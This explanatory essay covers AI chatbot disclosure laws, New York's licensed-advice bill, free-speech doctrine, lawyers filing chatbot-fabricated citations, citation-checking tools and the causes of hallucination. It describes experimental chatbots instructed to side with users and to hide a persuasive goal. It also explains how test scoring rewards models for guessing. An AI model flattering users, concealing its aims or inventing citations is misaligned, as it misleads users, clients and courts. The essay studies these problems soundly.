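Two experiments in 2026 tested notices like the ones these laws require. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Throughout the conversation, one group saw a banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The banner made no detectable difference to how much people trusted the chatbot, how understood they felt, or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

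Other groups saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less and were less inclined to use it again, but they remained about as sure that they were in the right. The strongest banner may still have had a small benefit. The data are consistent with it reducing people's belief that they were right by up to 0.20 standard deviations, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth detecting. None of the banners reduced people's sense of being understood or cared for, which may be what attaches them to a companion.

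Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk briefly with a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no notice, a second saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide that goal.

| Notice | Average shift toward the policy, on a 100-point scale |
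|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, so they had not overlooked it. More likely, they learned nothing new from it, since 98% or 99% of every group, including the one without a label, said afterward that they had talked with an AI chatbot. People did learn something from seeing the chatbot's instructions, and this cut the chatbot's influence in half. Disclosing instructions may work less well once people have seen many such notices, and it depends on the company reporting them honestly.

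Both experiments support the view that telling people they are talking to a chatbot does little for those who have already guessed. They don't show whether reminders hurt lonely users. The participants were paid volunteers who had a single conversation with a chatbot they had no attachment to, and neither team repeated the notice or measured loneliness or distress.

The results support showing notices when users might be unsure whether they are talking to a chatbot. Utah's rule does this directly by requiring a chatbot to disclose what it is when a user asks. New York's daily reminder mostly reaches people who already know. Some users may still need it, such as young children or people who have trouble telling what is real, but a line of text is least likely to be enough for them.

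Article 50 is closer to Utah's approach. It became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. Chatbot providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. They do not have to repeat the notice. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because obvious cases are exempt, the duty matters most for systems that could pass as human, such as a voice on a customer service line, and less for people like the British volunteers, who signed up to chat in a survey window and did not need to be told.

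New York has since supplemented its reminders with constraints for children. Levy reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law in October 2026 that bans a dozen kinds of "unsafe" companion feature for users under 18. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and violations could lead to damages or the chatbot's shutdown. California passed a law in September 2026 that requires developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to eliminate those risks, and undergo an independent audit.

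### New York's bill on licensed advice

New York's S7263 would limit the protection a company gets from a notice more than any of these laws do. As Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced it in April 2025, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would have forbidden a chatbot's proprietor to let the chatbot give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The bill covered law and more than a dozen other professions, including medicine, psychology, pharmacy and engineering. People harmed by a violation could have sued for their losses, and for their legal fees if the violation was willful.

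The bill required a notice that the chatbot was AI, in text at least as large as the largest on the website. A proprietor could not escape liability merely by giving this notice, so the usual argument for companies, that users knew they were not talking to a doctor, would have failed.

In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) pointed out that New York already makes it a crime to pretend to have a professional license, and argued that the same standard should apply to a chatbot that gives users a false medical license number. A committee of lawyers also backed the bill in the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), because detailed advice from chatbots can mislead the public. But the committee had significant concerns that covering so many professions at once could discourage legitimate uses of AI, and it recommended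 starting with the areas where people's health, safety or constitutional rights are most at stake.

The lawyer Oliver Roberts argued against the bill in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). He agreed that a chatbot should not pose as a lawyer, but objected that the bill reached far beyond impersonation. A company could be liable even if its chatbot claimed no license and stated plainly that it was AI. The bill also did not define "substantive" or explain what it meant to "permit" a response. He argued that companies would protect themselves by blocking anything close to legal help, which would most hurt people who represent themselves in court because they can't afford a lawyer.

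Gonzalez wrote that users could still get general information as long as the chatbot did not present it as coming from a licensed professional, but the bill's original text contained no such condition. It referred to existing rules on unlicensed practice, which do not forbid every remark about law or medicine, but a company would have had to guess which remarks a court would find unlawful. The bill exempted developers that license their technology to another company's chatbot. Roberts overstated this exemption when he wrote that it covered the developers of models such as ChatGPT. OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself and would have been liable for it.

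The sponsors then narrowed the bill. The amended version of *An Act to amend the general business law*, from 26 May 2026, only forbids operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional. It no longer allows private suits, but the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. Telling users that the chatbot is an AI still does not waive liability. The amended bill is close to the law against false claims that Roberts had recommended, and it does not cover most harmful advice. ChatGPT Health's advice to the man with asthma to wait a day or two would not violate it unless the tool had posed as a doctor.

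The amendment also added an exception for users who intentionally get around an operator's safeguards or terms of service. An operator whose terms forbid users to ask for professional role-play might try to rely on those terms again by arguing that anyone who typed "act as my therapist" had circumvented them. The word "intentionally" should limit that argument, since few people read the terms.

S7263 has not become law. The Senate's technology committee approved it in the same package as a bill on unsafe chatbot features for minors, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. Hochul signed restrictions on such features for minors in October, but S7263 stalled. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that it went to the Senate Rules Committee in June 2025 and again on 5 June 2026, and records no vote by the full Senate. The Assembly's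 version was awaiting a vote at the start of June. If neither chamber acts before the legislature's two-year term ends in December, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

### Why a notice is easier to defend in court than a ban

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that forbid or compel speech, but the Supreme Court is more lenient toward some required notices. The leading case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device, promising that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but not mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio discipline him for that omission, but not for the truthful legal advice in the advertisement.

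The Court reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because it informs consumers. Unlike a ban, which deprives them of information, a factual notice gives them more, and a business has little legitimate interest in withholding plain facts about its own services. A state may therefore require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about those services if the notice is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A law that bans speech because of its content must usually pass strict scrutiny, which few laws do. The state must prove that it has a compelling interest and has restricted no more speech than necessary.

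*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the notices that states can require. California had ordered licensed pregnancy clinics that opposed abortion to tell clients about free or low-cost abortions available elsewhere. The Court held that this notice was controversial and was not about the clinics' own services. Unlicensed centers had to state that they were unlicensed. That statement was factual, but the Court found the requirement too burdensome because it could force a two-word billboard to carry 29 more words in as many as 13 languages. "You are talking to an AI" should easily qualify as an uncontroversial statement about the chatbot's own service. S7263's notice might still be too burdensome because of its size, which the state bar's committee had already called impracticable.

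In *NIFLA*, the Court also rejected the idea that speech by professionals generally deserves less protection, although states may still regulate professional conduct that involves speech only incidentally. *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) concerned the limits of that exception. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado who used only conversation, challenged a state ban on therapy meant to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court held that the ban, as applied to her therapy, regulated speech according to viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have judged it more strictly.

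The decision makes it harder for a state to defend limits on therapeutic conversation as regulation of conduct rather than speech. The Illinois law could still survive because it regulates who may offer therapy, regardless of their views, whereas Chiles already had a license and objected to a rule about which views she could express. The original S7263 would have been more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it banned "information". The amended bill is easier to defend because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims.

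All of this assumes that a chatbot's output is speech, which the courts have not settled. A company can argue that it shapes the output through training and instructions, much as an editor shapes a newspaper. The opposing view is that nobody at the company intends or even knows what the chatbot tells a particular user. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that decisions a company leaves to AI might deserve less protection than those its employees make.

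A mother sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used its companion service, Character.AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the case.

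Users' right to receive information could matter more than the company's right to speak. Even if a chatbot's words are nobody's speech, a person who wants to know how to answer an eviction notice has an interest in reading them. A state that banned chatbots from giving legal information would have to justify overriding that interest, whereas a required warning would leave the information available.

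## Fabricated legal citations: what warning lawyers achieved

A warning about chatbots should help lawyers more than it helps most people. They can usually look up a court decision in minutes. They have a professional duty to check what they file, and a judge can punish them if they don't. A patient who doubts a chatbot's advice about breathlessness has none of these advantages.

The first widely reported case of citations fabricated by a chatbot was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury suit against an airline. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, describes it in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his database of court decisions about such errors. Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, Mata's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions,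 which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

### The warnings that followed

The case made news around the world. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, recalls expecting the publicity to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. He now calls that assumption naive.

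Professional bodies and courts added their own warnings. In July 2024 the American Bar Association, in Formal Opinion 512, told managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI and said that the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. In May 2025 the federal court for the Southern District of Texas issued a standing order cautioning everyone who files there against using AI without checking its output. More than 300 federal judges now have standing orders or local rules on AI, according to an expert quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Law Firms Grapple With Hallucinated Legal Logic, Shadow AI*.

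Some courts considered making lawyers certify that they had checked their filings. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed that everyone filing a document certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the AI-generated text for accuracy. It decided against the rule, as eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) notes. Florida's Supreme Court adopted a requirement in May 2026 to verify in filings that the cited authorities exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Like a permission prompt, a certification makes the lawyer stop and confirm something but does not check whether it is true. It also largely repeats an existing duty, since a lawyer who signs a filing already vouches for its legal claims.

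Fines rose as well. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 and published its opinion "as a warning" to others.

### How the count grew

Charlotin's database contained 149 decisions in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025). It contained 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A decision must normally find or imply that someone relied on hallucinated material to be included, though Charlotin includes some in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed.

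Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analyzed the database in October 2026, when it held 2,184 decisions. Of these, 1,492 came from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American decisions and lawyers for 587. The table shows when courts issued the decisions involving lawyers.

| Year | US decisions involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
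| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

People representing themselves are also the larger group in Britain. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 entries, of which 64% involve people representing themselves, 18% involve lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Bar guidance and professional training don't reach people who represent themselves, and many of them have no subscription to a legal database.

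The worldwide quarterly count has begun to fall. Robert gives 462 decisions for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The fall may shrink as Charlotin finds more decisions. In May he estimated 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, well below the figure he now has for the first quarter.

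### Why the count cannot show that warnings failed

The number of US decisions involving lawyers rose about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025, after two years of warnings. That looks like failure, but the count is the product of four quantities:

decisions = *N* × *s* × *d* × *r*

Here *N* is the number of filings that lawyers prepare with AI, *s* is the share that still contain a fabrication when filed, *d* is the share of those that an opponent or judge detects, and *r* is the share of detected cases that lead to a decision in the database. A warning is meant to reduce *s*, but the other three can rise at the same time and hide its effect.

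The number of decisions in the database can rise whether fabrications become more or less common in filings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2024 lawyers filed 10,000 documents prepared with AI, 2% contained a fabrication, courts detected 10% of those, and 70% of the detected cases entered the database. That makes 14 decisions. If the next year brought 100,000 such filings, a fabrication rate of 1% and a detection rate of 30%, there would be 210 decisions, close to the real figure, even though the fabrication rate had halved. There would also be 210 decisions if the fabrication rate had doubled to 4%, with 50,000 filings and a detection rate of 15%.

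AI use and detection have both probably increased. Nearly 70% of lawyers in a survey cited by Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden 'AI Tax' May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) said they used AI in legal research. Judges and opponents now know what to look for, and some have software that checks citations. eDiscovery Today doubted that better detection explained the growth in cases, because better detection should also have turned up many more from 2023 and 2024. That objection is weak, since few people have reason to reread the briefs in a closed case.

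The recent fall is just as hard to interpret. Charlotin credits it largely to better models and tools, which would mean that improved output reduced fabrications where warnings had not. Fabrications may also have become harder to spot. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A reader can discover that a case doesn't exist by searching for its name, but has to open a real case to discover that a quotation from it is false.

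To measure the rate of fabricated citations properly, researchers would need to draw a random sample of filings from each year and check every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. The sample should begin before ChatGPT's release, because lawyers misquoted cases then too. Researchers would also need to know which filings involved AI and how many fabrications lawyers caught before filing, which no public record shows. To isolate the effect of a standing order, they could compare courts that adopted one at different times. Large samples are feasible. Stanford researchers have examined 127,518 civil complaints filed from 2020 through 2026 in four county courts, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. Oliver Roberts, the lawyer who opposed New York's bill on licensed advice, has proposed that courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office, as Lawyer Ex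 Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) notes. That would improve the count of detected cases but would not reveal undetected ones.

Charlotin himself doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered", and Fortune (2025) called them outliers. Both may be right. If most lawyers check their citations, warnings may be part of the reason, but the database can't show this because it contains only failures.

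Some lawyers have cited fabricated cases even after a very specific warning. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had learned that a precedent he cited was made up. He had promised not to repeat the mistake, then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal in which a lawyer filed 23 fake citations, many of them after he knew about the problem.

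### Where the checking broke down

Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, from June 2023 to early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, half were lawyers practicing alone and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. Such lawyers often have heavy caseloads and little help, while large firms may have more staff to catch errors before filing. But most American law practices are small, and Pfefferkorn did not compare her figures with the profession as a whole, so they don't establish that a lawyer in a small firm is more likely to file a fabrication.

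404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collected lawyers' explanations from court records. The lawyers faced punishment, so they had reason to present themselves well, and they most often blamed their assistants. Still, their accounts match the steps by which a warning changes what someone does.

| Step | What a lawyer told the court |
|---|---|
| Notice the warning | A California lawyer did not know that AI often invents legal sources |
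| Doubt the answer | A lawyer in Washington, D.C., had never had trouble with Lexis's AI tool and "failed to heed the warning" it gave |
| Check it | An Indiana lawyer had three days to file, gave the drafting to a paralegal and had no time for a careful review |
| Check successfully | A Louisiana lawyer verified citations with an AI-assisted Westlaw product instead of Westlaw's ordinary database |

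Time pressure affects even people who know the risks. Scientific American describes an experiment in which a warning about inaccurate source summaries made students check the summaries more often, while a similar warning about math had no significant effect. Some students blamed the time limit.

Delegation separates the person who receives the warning from the person who uses the AI. A Florida lawyer handling an appeal for free hired an outside paralegal to help draft the brief, then filed it without looking up the authorities or realizing that AI had written some of it. Having several lawyers sign doesn't necessarily help, because each may assume that another has checked. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found in February that five lawyers for one company had all broken the federal rule on signatures by signing filings with fabricated authority.

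Lawyers who trust a specialist legal tool are less likely to doubt its output. The records named an AI tool in only 34 of Pfefferkorn's cases, with ChatGPT named in 18, Westlaw's tools in six and Lexis's in three. A lawyer who has relied on Westlaw for twenty years has good reason to trust its database and may extend that trust to an AI feature sold under the same name. Sellers have encouraged this. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that Charlotin compared sellers' past and present marketing and found that most had overstated how well their tools prevented hallucinations before backtracking.

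The penalty may also seem small compared with the work of checking citations. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American decisions involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. Suppose a brief has 30 citations, each takes five minutes to check, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Checking would cost $750, which is less than the expected penalty only if the chance of a $3,000 penalty exceeds one in four. Suspension and public embarrassment can do far more harm, but a lawyer rushing to meet a deadline may not think about them.

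### Two orders from 2026

In January 2026 the defendants in a Delaware dispute over legal fees told the court that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The lawyer who had signed it admitted the next day that he had revised it with AI without verifying the citations. According to Brinsa, he then filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place, and complained that his opponents should have raised the matter with him first.

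In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over fabricated citations in a filing. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and led internal training. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its course on AI ethics. He had assigned the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and did not look at the authorities himself before filing. Will did not send him for more training, because he had already taken several courses and taught the subject. She spared the firm joint responsibility because of its policy and training, although these had not prevented the error.

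More information about hallucinations would hardly have helped him. The check failed, and so did his response once he knew the quotations were false. A rule against filing the brief until someone had opened each cited decision and marked the supporting passage would have addressed the failed check. One Texas lawyer told a court that he had adopted a similar rule, requiring staff to give him a printout of every cited case with the relevant passage highlighted.

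An Oregon federal court was much harsher in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The plaintiffs' lawyers had deleted fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law they were cited for, which the court called a coverup. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) reports that the court imposed a $15,500 sanction, struck the plaintiffs' main briefs and permanently dismissed their claims. It also ordered their lawyers to pay the defendants' legal fees for that part of the case, more than $94,000. The lead lawyer owed most of the fees, and the local lawyer owed 15% for failing to take a meaningful part in the work. The court was also punishing other violations, including a false word count.

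### Who pays when a lawyer does not check

The clients in *Couvrette* lost their claims. In another case, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose brief appealing a murder conviction contained police testimony that ChatGPT invented, as The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports. Clients usually can't know that a brief needs checking and may never have seen the chatbot's notice. The plaintiffs in the Delaware case, however, won on the merits.

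Opponents have to search for decisions that don't exist and explain the problem to the judge. Courts sometimes make the offending lawyer reimburse these opponents, but most of the American decisions in Vaquill's count record no payment. Even an award can be hard to collect. In Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a judge noted that a lawyer had given the "runaround" to the people he owed.

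Fake citations take up time that courts could spend on other cases. In Laredo, Texas, Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo complained that one of the country's busiest courts had few resources for "ferreting out erroneous AI citations", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Fake opinions can also spread beyond the case in which they began. When Judge Castel attached one of the invented *Mata* opinions to his order as an example, Westlaw and Lexis both added its full text to their databases, with links to other fake cases, and removed it within days.

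In the break-even rule, the loss *L* from a harmful answer has to include what clients, opponents and courts lose, but a lawyer deciding whether to spend another two hours checking may consider only the risk to himself. Opponents can't be relied on to catch what he misses. Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that in June 2026 a judge removed lawyers from a case after discovering that both sides were using AI.

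## Can a false citation be stopped before the user sees it?

A chatbot company could check citations before showing them, leaving fewer errors for lawyers and the public to catch. How well this would work depends on the kind of error. Charlotin sorts most of the errors in his database into three kinds, and each needs a different check.

| Error | Example | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the inventions in *Mata* | A database of real cases |
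| The case exists, but the quotation is false | A brief quotes a sentence that the court never wrote | The full text of the decision |
| The case exists, but does not support the claim | A brief cites *Zauderer* as letting states require any factual notice | A judgment about what the decision means |

In *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration*, an Arizona case, Charlotin counted three fabricated cases, five false quotations and six misrepresentations of case law in a single filing. Software that only checked whether the cited cases exist would have caught 3 of these 14 errors.

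### Looking up an invented case

Suppose a chatbot drafts a sentence about airlines' duties to passengers and cites "*Alder v. Northfield Airways*, 576 U.S. 644 (2018)". The case is invented for this example, but the volume and page numbers are real. *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, begins on page 644 of volume 576 of the *United States Reports*. A checking program could handle the citation in four steps.

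1. **Extract it.** The program finds "576 U.S. 644" in the draft. The nonprofit Free Law Project built a parser for this, called Eyecite, with a Harvard laboratory after analyzing more than 50 million citations.
2. **Look it up.** The program sends the volume, series and page to a database. CourtListener, Free Law Project's free collection of court decisions, returns the record for *Obergefell*. For a page where no case begins, such as 1 U.S. 200, it returns "not found".
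3. **Compare the details.** The court is right, but the record has a different name and year.
4. **Show, correct or withhold it.** Here the program should withhold the citation.

The comparison in step 3 is essential because the lookup needs only the volume, series and page, according to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*. A program that relied on the lookup alone would approve the invented airline case. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally made a similar mistake, linking a fake case to the real one with the same citation. Lexis is now changing its system to prevent this.

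Automatic correction is safe only for small slips, such as the missing periods in "576 US 644". If the program replaced the invented name with *Obergefell*, the citation would be real but would have nothing to do with airlines. Searching by name carries the same risk. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* never existed, but a search for it could return *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, an unrelated case that a New York federal court decided in 2008.

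Withholding the citation also leaves the sentence about airlines without support, so the program should remove or flag that sentence too. Otherwise it would do what the lawyers in *Couvrette* did when they deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law.

### Real cases that a checker rejects

In June 2025 the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi tried CiteCheck AI, a tool that compares citations with CourtListener's records. It identified every invented case in the *Mata* filing in about 50 seconds. It also caught the fake citations that Ambrogi had added to one of his own old briefs (LawSites, *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI*, 2025).

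However, it rejected several real cases in that brief. Some had only a Westlaw number, which the tool could not match to CourtListener's records. Others failed the name comparison, which required 80% similarity. In one case, the brief had "U.S. Dep't of Justice" where the database had "United States Department of Justice", and the tool scored the two case names as 71.7% similar. Lowering the threshold to 70% would have accepted this case, but it would also have accepted more invented names that resemble real ones. Expanding the abbreviations before the comparison would be a better solution.

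Gaps in the database also cause false positives. CourtListener holds over 99% of the American decisions that count as precedent, according to Vaquill's *Is CourtListener Reliable and Free?*, but some of its records lack page numbers or the alternative citations for the same decision. A lookup can therefore fail even when the database contains the decision. Some citations are ambiguous. For example, "1 H. 150" could refer to any of three series of reports, two of which have a case at that page. The lookup doesn't cover statutes or law journals.

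Even a low false positive rate matters when most citations are real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 citations are fabricated, and that a checker catches all 10 but also rejects 5% of the real ones. About 50 of the roughly 60 citations it rejects would be real.

That is still a great help to a lawyer, since looking up 60 citations takes much less time than looking up 1,000. Ambrogi was happy to accept the false alarms because he preferred too much caution to too little. But if a chatbot silently withheld all 60, its users would lose 50 real precedents. The chatbot should therefore withhold a citation only if the database has a different case at that page, which means the citation is wrong. If the database has nothing there, the case may still be real, and the chatbot could add a targeted warning such as "not found in CourtListener" so that the user knows exactly what to check.

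Ambrogi's trial covered only two documents, so it can't show how accurate such tools are. A proper test would use a large mix of real and invented citations, including obscure and unpublished cases, and report the miss rate and the false positive rate separately.

The lookup is cheap. CiteCheck AI cost $25 a month for up to 100 reports, or as little as 25 cents per document, while a lawyer's time to check one brief cost $750 in the earlier example. The lawyer would learn much more, though, because reading a case shows what it says as well as that it exists.

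Free Law Project has offered its citation lookup to developers since 2024. Lissner (2024), in *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*, presented it as a guardrail for people using AI to write legal text. O'Diah (2026), in *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*, reports that since May 2026 users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude have also been able to connect it to CourtListener and ask it to verify citations. But this check runs only on request, so it still depends on the user doubting a citation. Anthropic would have to run the check on every legal answer to make it an output constraint.

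### Checking quotations

Once a program has found the right decision, it can search it for the quoted words. The program has to allow for legitimate changes, because lawyers replace omitted words with an ellipsis and put altered words in brackets. Scanning errors may also make a genuine quotation look false.

Approximate matching is riskier for quotations than for names. If one word of a 20-word quotation is wrong, 95% of the words still match, but changing "may" to "must" can turn a permission into a duty. So the program should require an exact match, apart from marked changes, and show the user the real passage when the match fails.

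Removing the quotation marks doesn't solve the problem. The lawyer in the Delaware fee dispute removed them but left his false descriptions of the cases in place. His corrected brief would have passed a check for false quotations.

### Whether the case supports the claim

A brief could cite a real case, *Zauderer*, and accurately quote its phrase "purely factual and uncontroversial," but wrongly claim that the case lets states require any factual notice. *Zauderer* also requires that the notice not be unduly burdensome.

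To catch such an error, someone has to read enough of the decision to understand its limits. The quoted words might come from a dissent, or from an argument that the court described and then rejected. A later court may also have overturned the decision, and Charlotin labels citing an overturned decision as a separate error. Legal publishers track later rulings, but Vaquill notes that CourtListener has no editorial flag for whether a case is still good law.

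Software can help find suspicious claims. Charlotin developed a reference checker called PelAIkan and used it on a brief in *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, where the court had not determined whether any material was hallucinated. It identified at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations. A language model can also compare a claim with the text of a decision, but it may misread the decision as the model that wrote the claim did. Lawyers often disagree about what a case establishes, so there is no database of right answers to consult.

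A program can therefore reliably block many invented cases and false quotations, but it should usually flag a doubtful interpretation for a person to judge. After finding three fabricated cases and a false quotation in a filing by a man representing himself, a Montana court ordered him to supply the evidence himself by filing a paper copy of every source he cited.

### Searching before writing

A system can also reduce errors through retrieval-augmented generation. It searches a database for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's instructions, and the model then writes an answer based on them. This lets the model copy a citation from a real record instead of reconstructing one from memory.

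This should make invented cases rarer, but the search may return the wrong case, or the model may overstate what a passage supports. If the search finds nothing useful, the model may answer from memory. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, *Hallucination Free?*, which found that leading legal research tools using retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those figures are for older versions of the tools, and today's rates may differ, but they show that drawing on a trustworthy database was not enough to make the answers reliable.

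### Why models guess

When a model lacks a fact and a search doesn't supply it, the model can guess or abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written by four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, attributes models' frequent guessing to two stages of training.

In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

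Models are particularly prone to errors about facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Legal citations are arbitrary in the same way, because nothing about an airline dispute determines the page on which the decision begins. A model may therefore give the correct citation for *Obergefell*, which appears in many documents, but invent one for an obscure case.

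Kalai and colleagues derive a more general limit by comparing writing with a simpler task, telling valid statements from false ones. Imagine a mixture in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. A program sorts them by how probable the model considers each one. The model's own error rate when writing is then at least

2 × *m* − *v*/*e* − *δ*.

Here *m* is the share of statements that the program sorts wrongly, *v* is the number of valid responses to a question, and *e* is the number of wrong ones. *δ* measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and pretraining tends to keep this mismatch small. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so *v*/*e* is about 0.005. If the program sorts 10% of the statements wrongly and *δ* is close to zero, the model will give a wrong birthday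 at least 19% of the time.

In the second stage, developers train the model further to make it more useful and accurate. They could teach it to admit ignorance, but the tests they use to compare models usually discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with only a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined scored answers this way.

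*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people who rate a model's answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training can reward an invented answer more than "I don't know."

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the test's instructions. If *t* is the confidence that the test requires, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with confidence *q* then expects to score

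*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*.

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 70% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20, so the model should abstain. At 80%, it is 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20, so the model should answer.

The same calculation can set how confident a model must be before it answers in real use. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. In the high-stakes break-even example, where a wrong answer loses 1,000 and a right answer gains 10, it would need to be 99% sure. A lawyer looking for ideas to investigate could accept a much lower threshold than one about to file a brief.

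This explanation of guessing is plausible, but it rests on an analysis of incentives. The researchers did not compare similar models trained under different scoring rules. Developers also choose what to reward in training, so they could teach a model to abstain even if it lost a few points on popular tests.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Some researchers argue that hallucination is unavoidable, which might seem to leave warnings as the only remedy. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. The paper concludes that, if the result is correct, the practical aim should be "management and disclosure, not elimination".

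That conclusion goes further than the theorem. Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any disagreement between a model's output and the correct answer, and show that every model must hallucinate on some questions. The theorem would hold even if a model erred only once in a billion answers, so it doesn't establish how often models hallucinate or whether they do so on questions that people ask.

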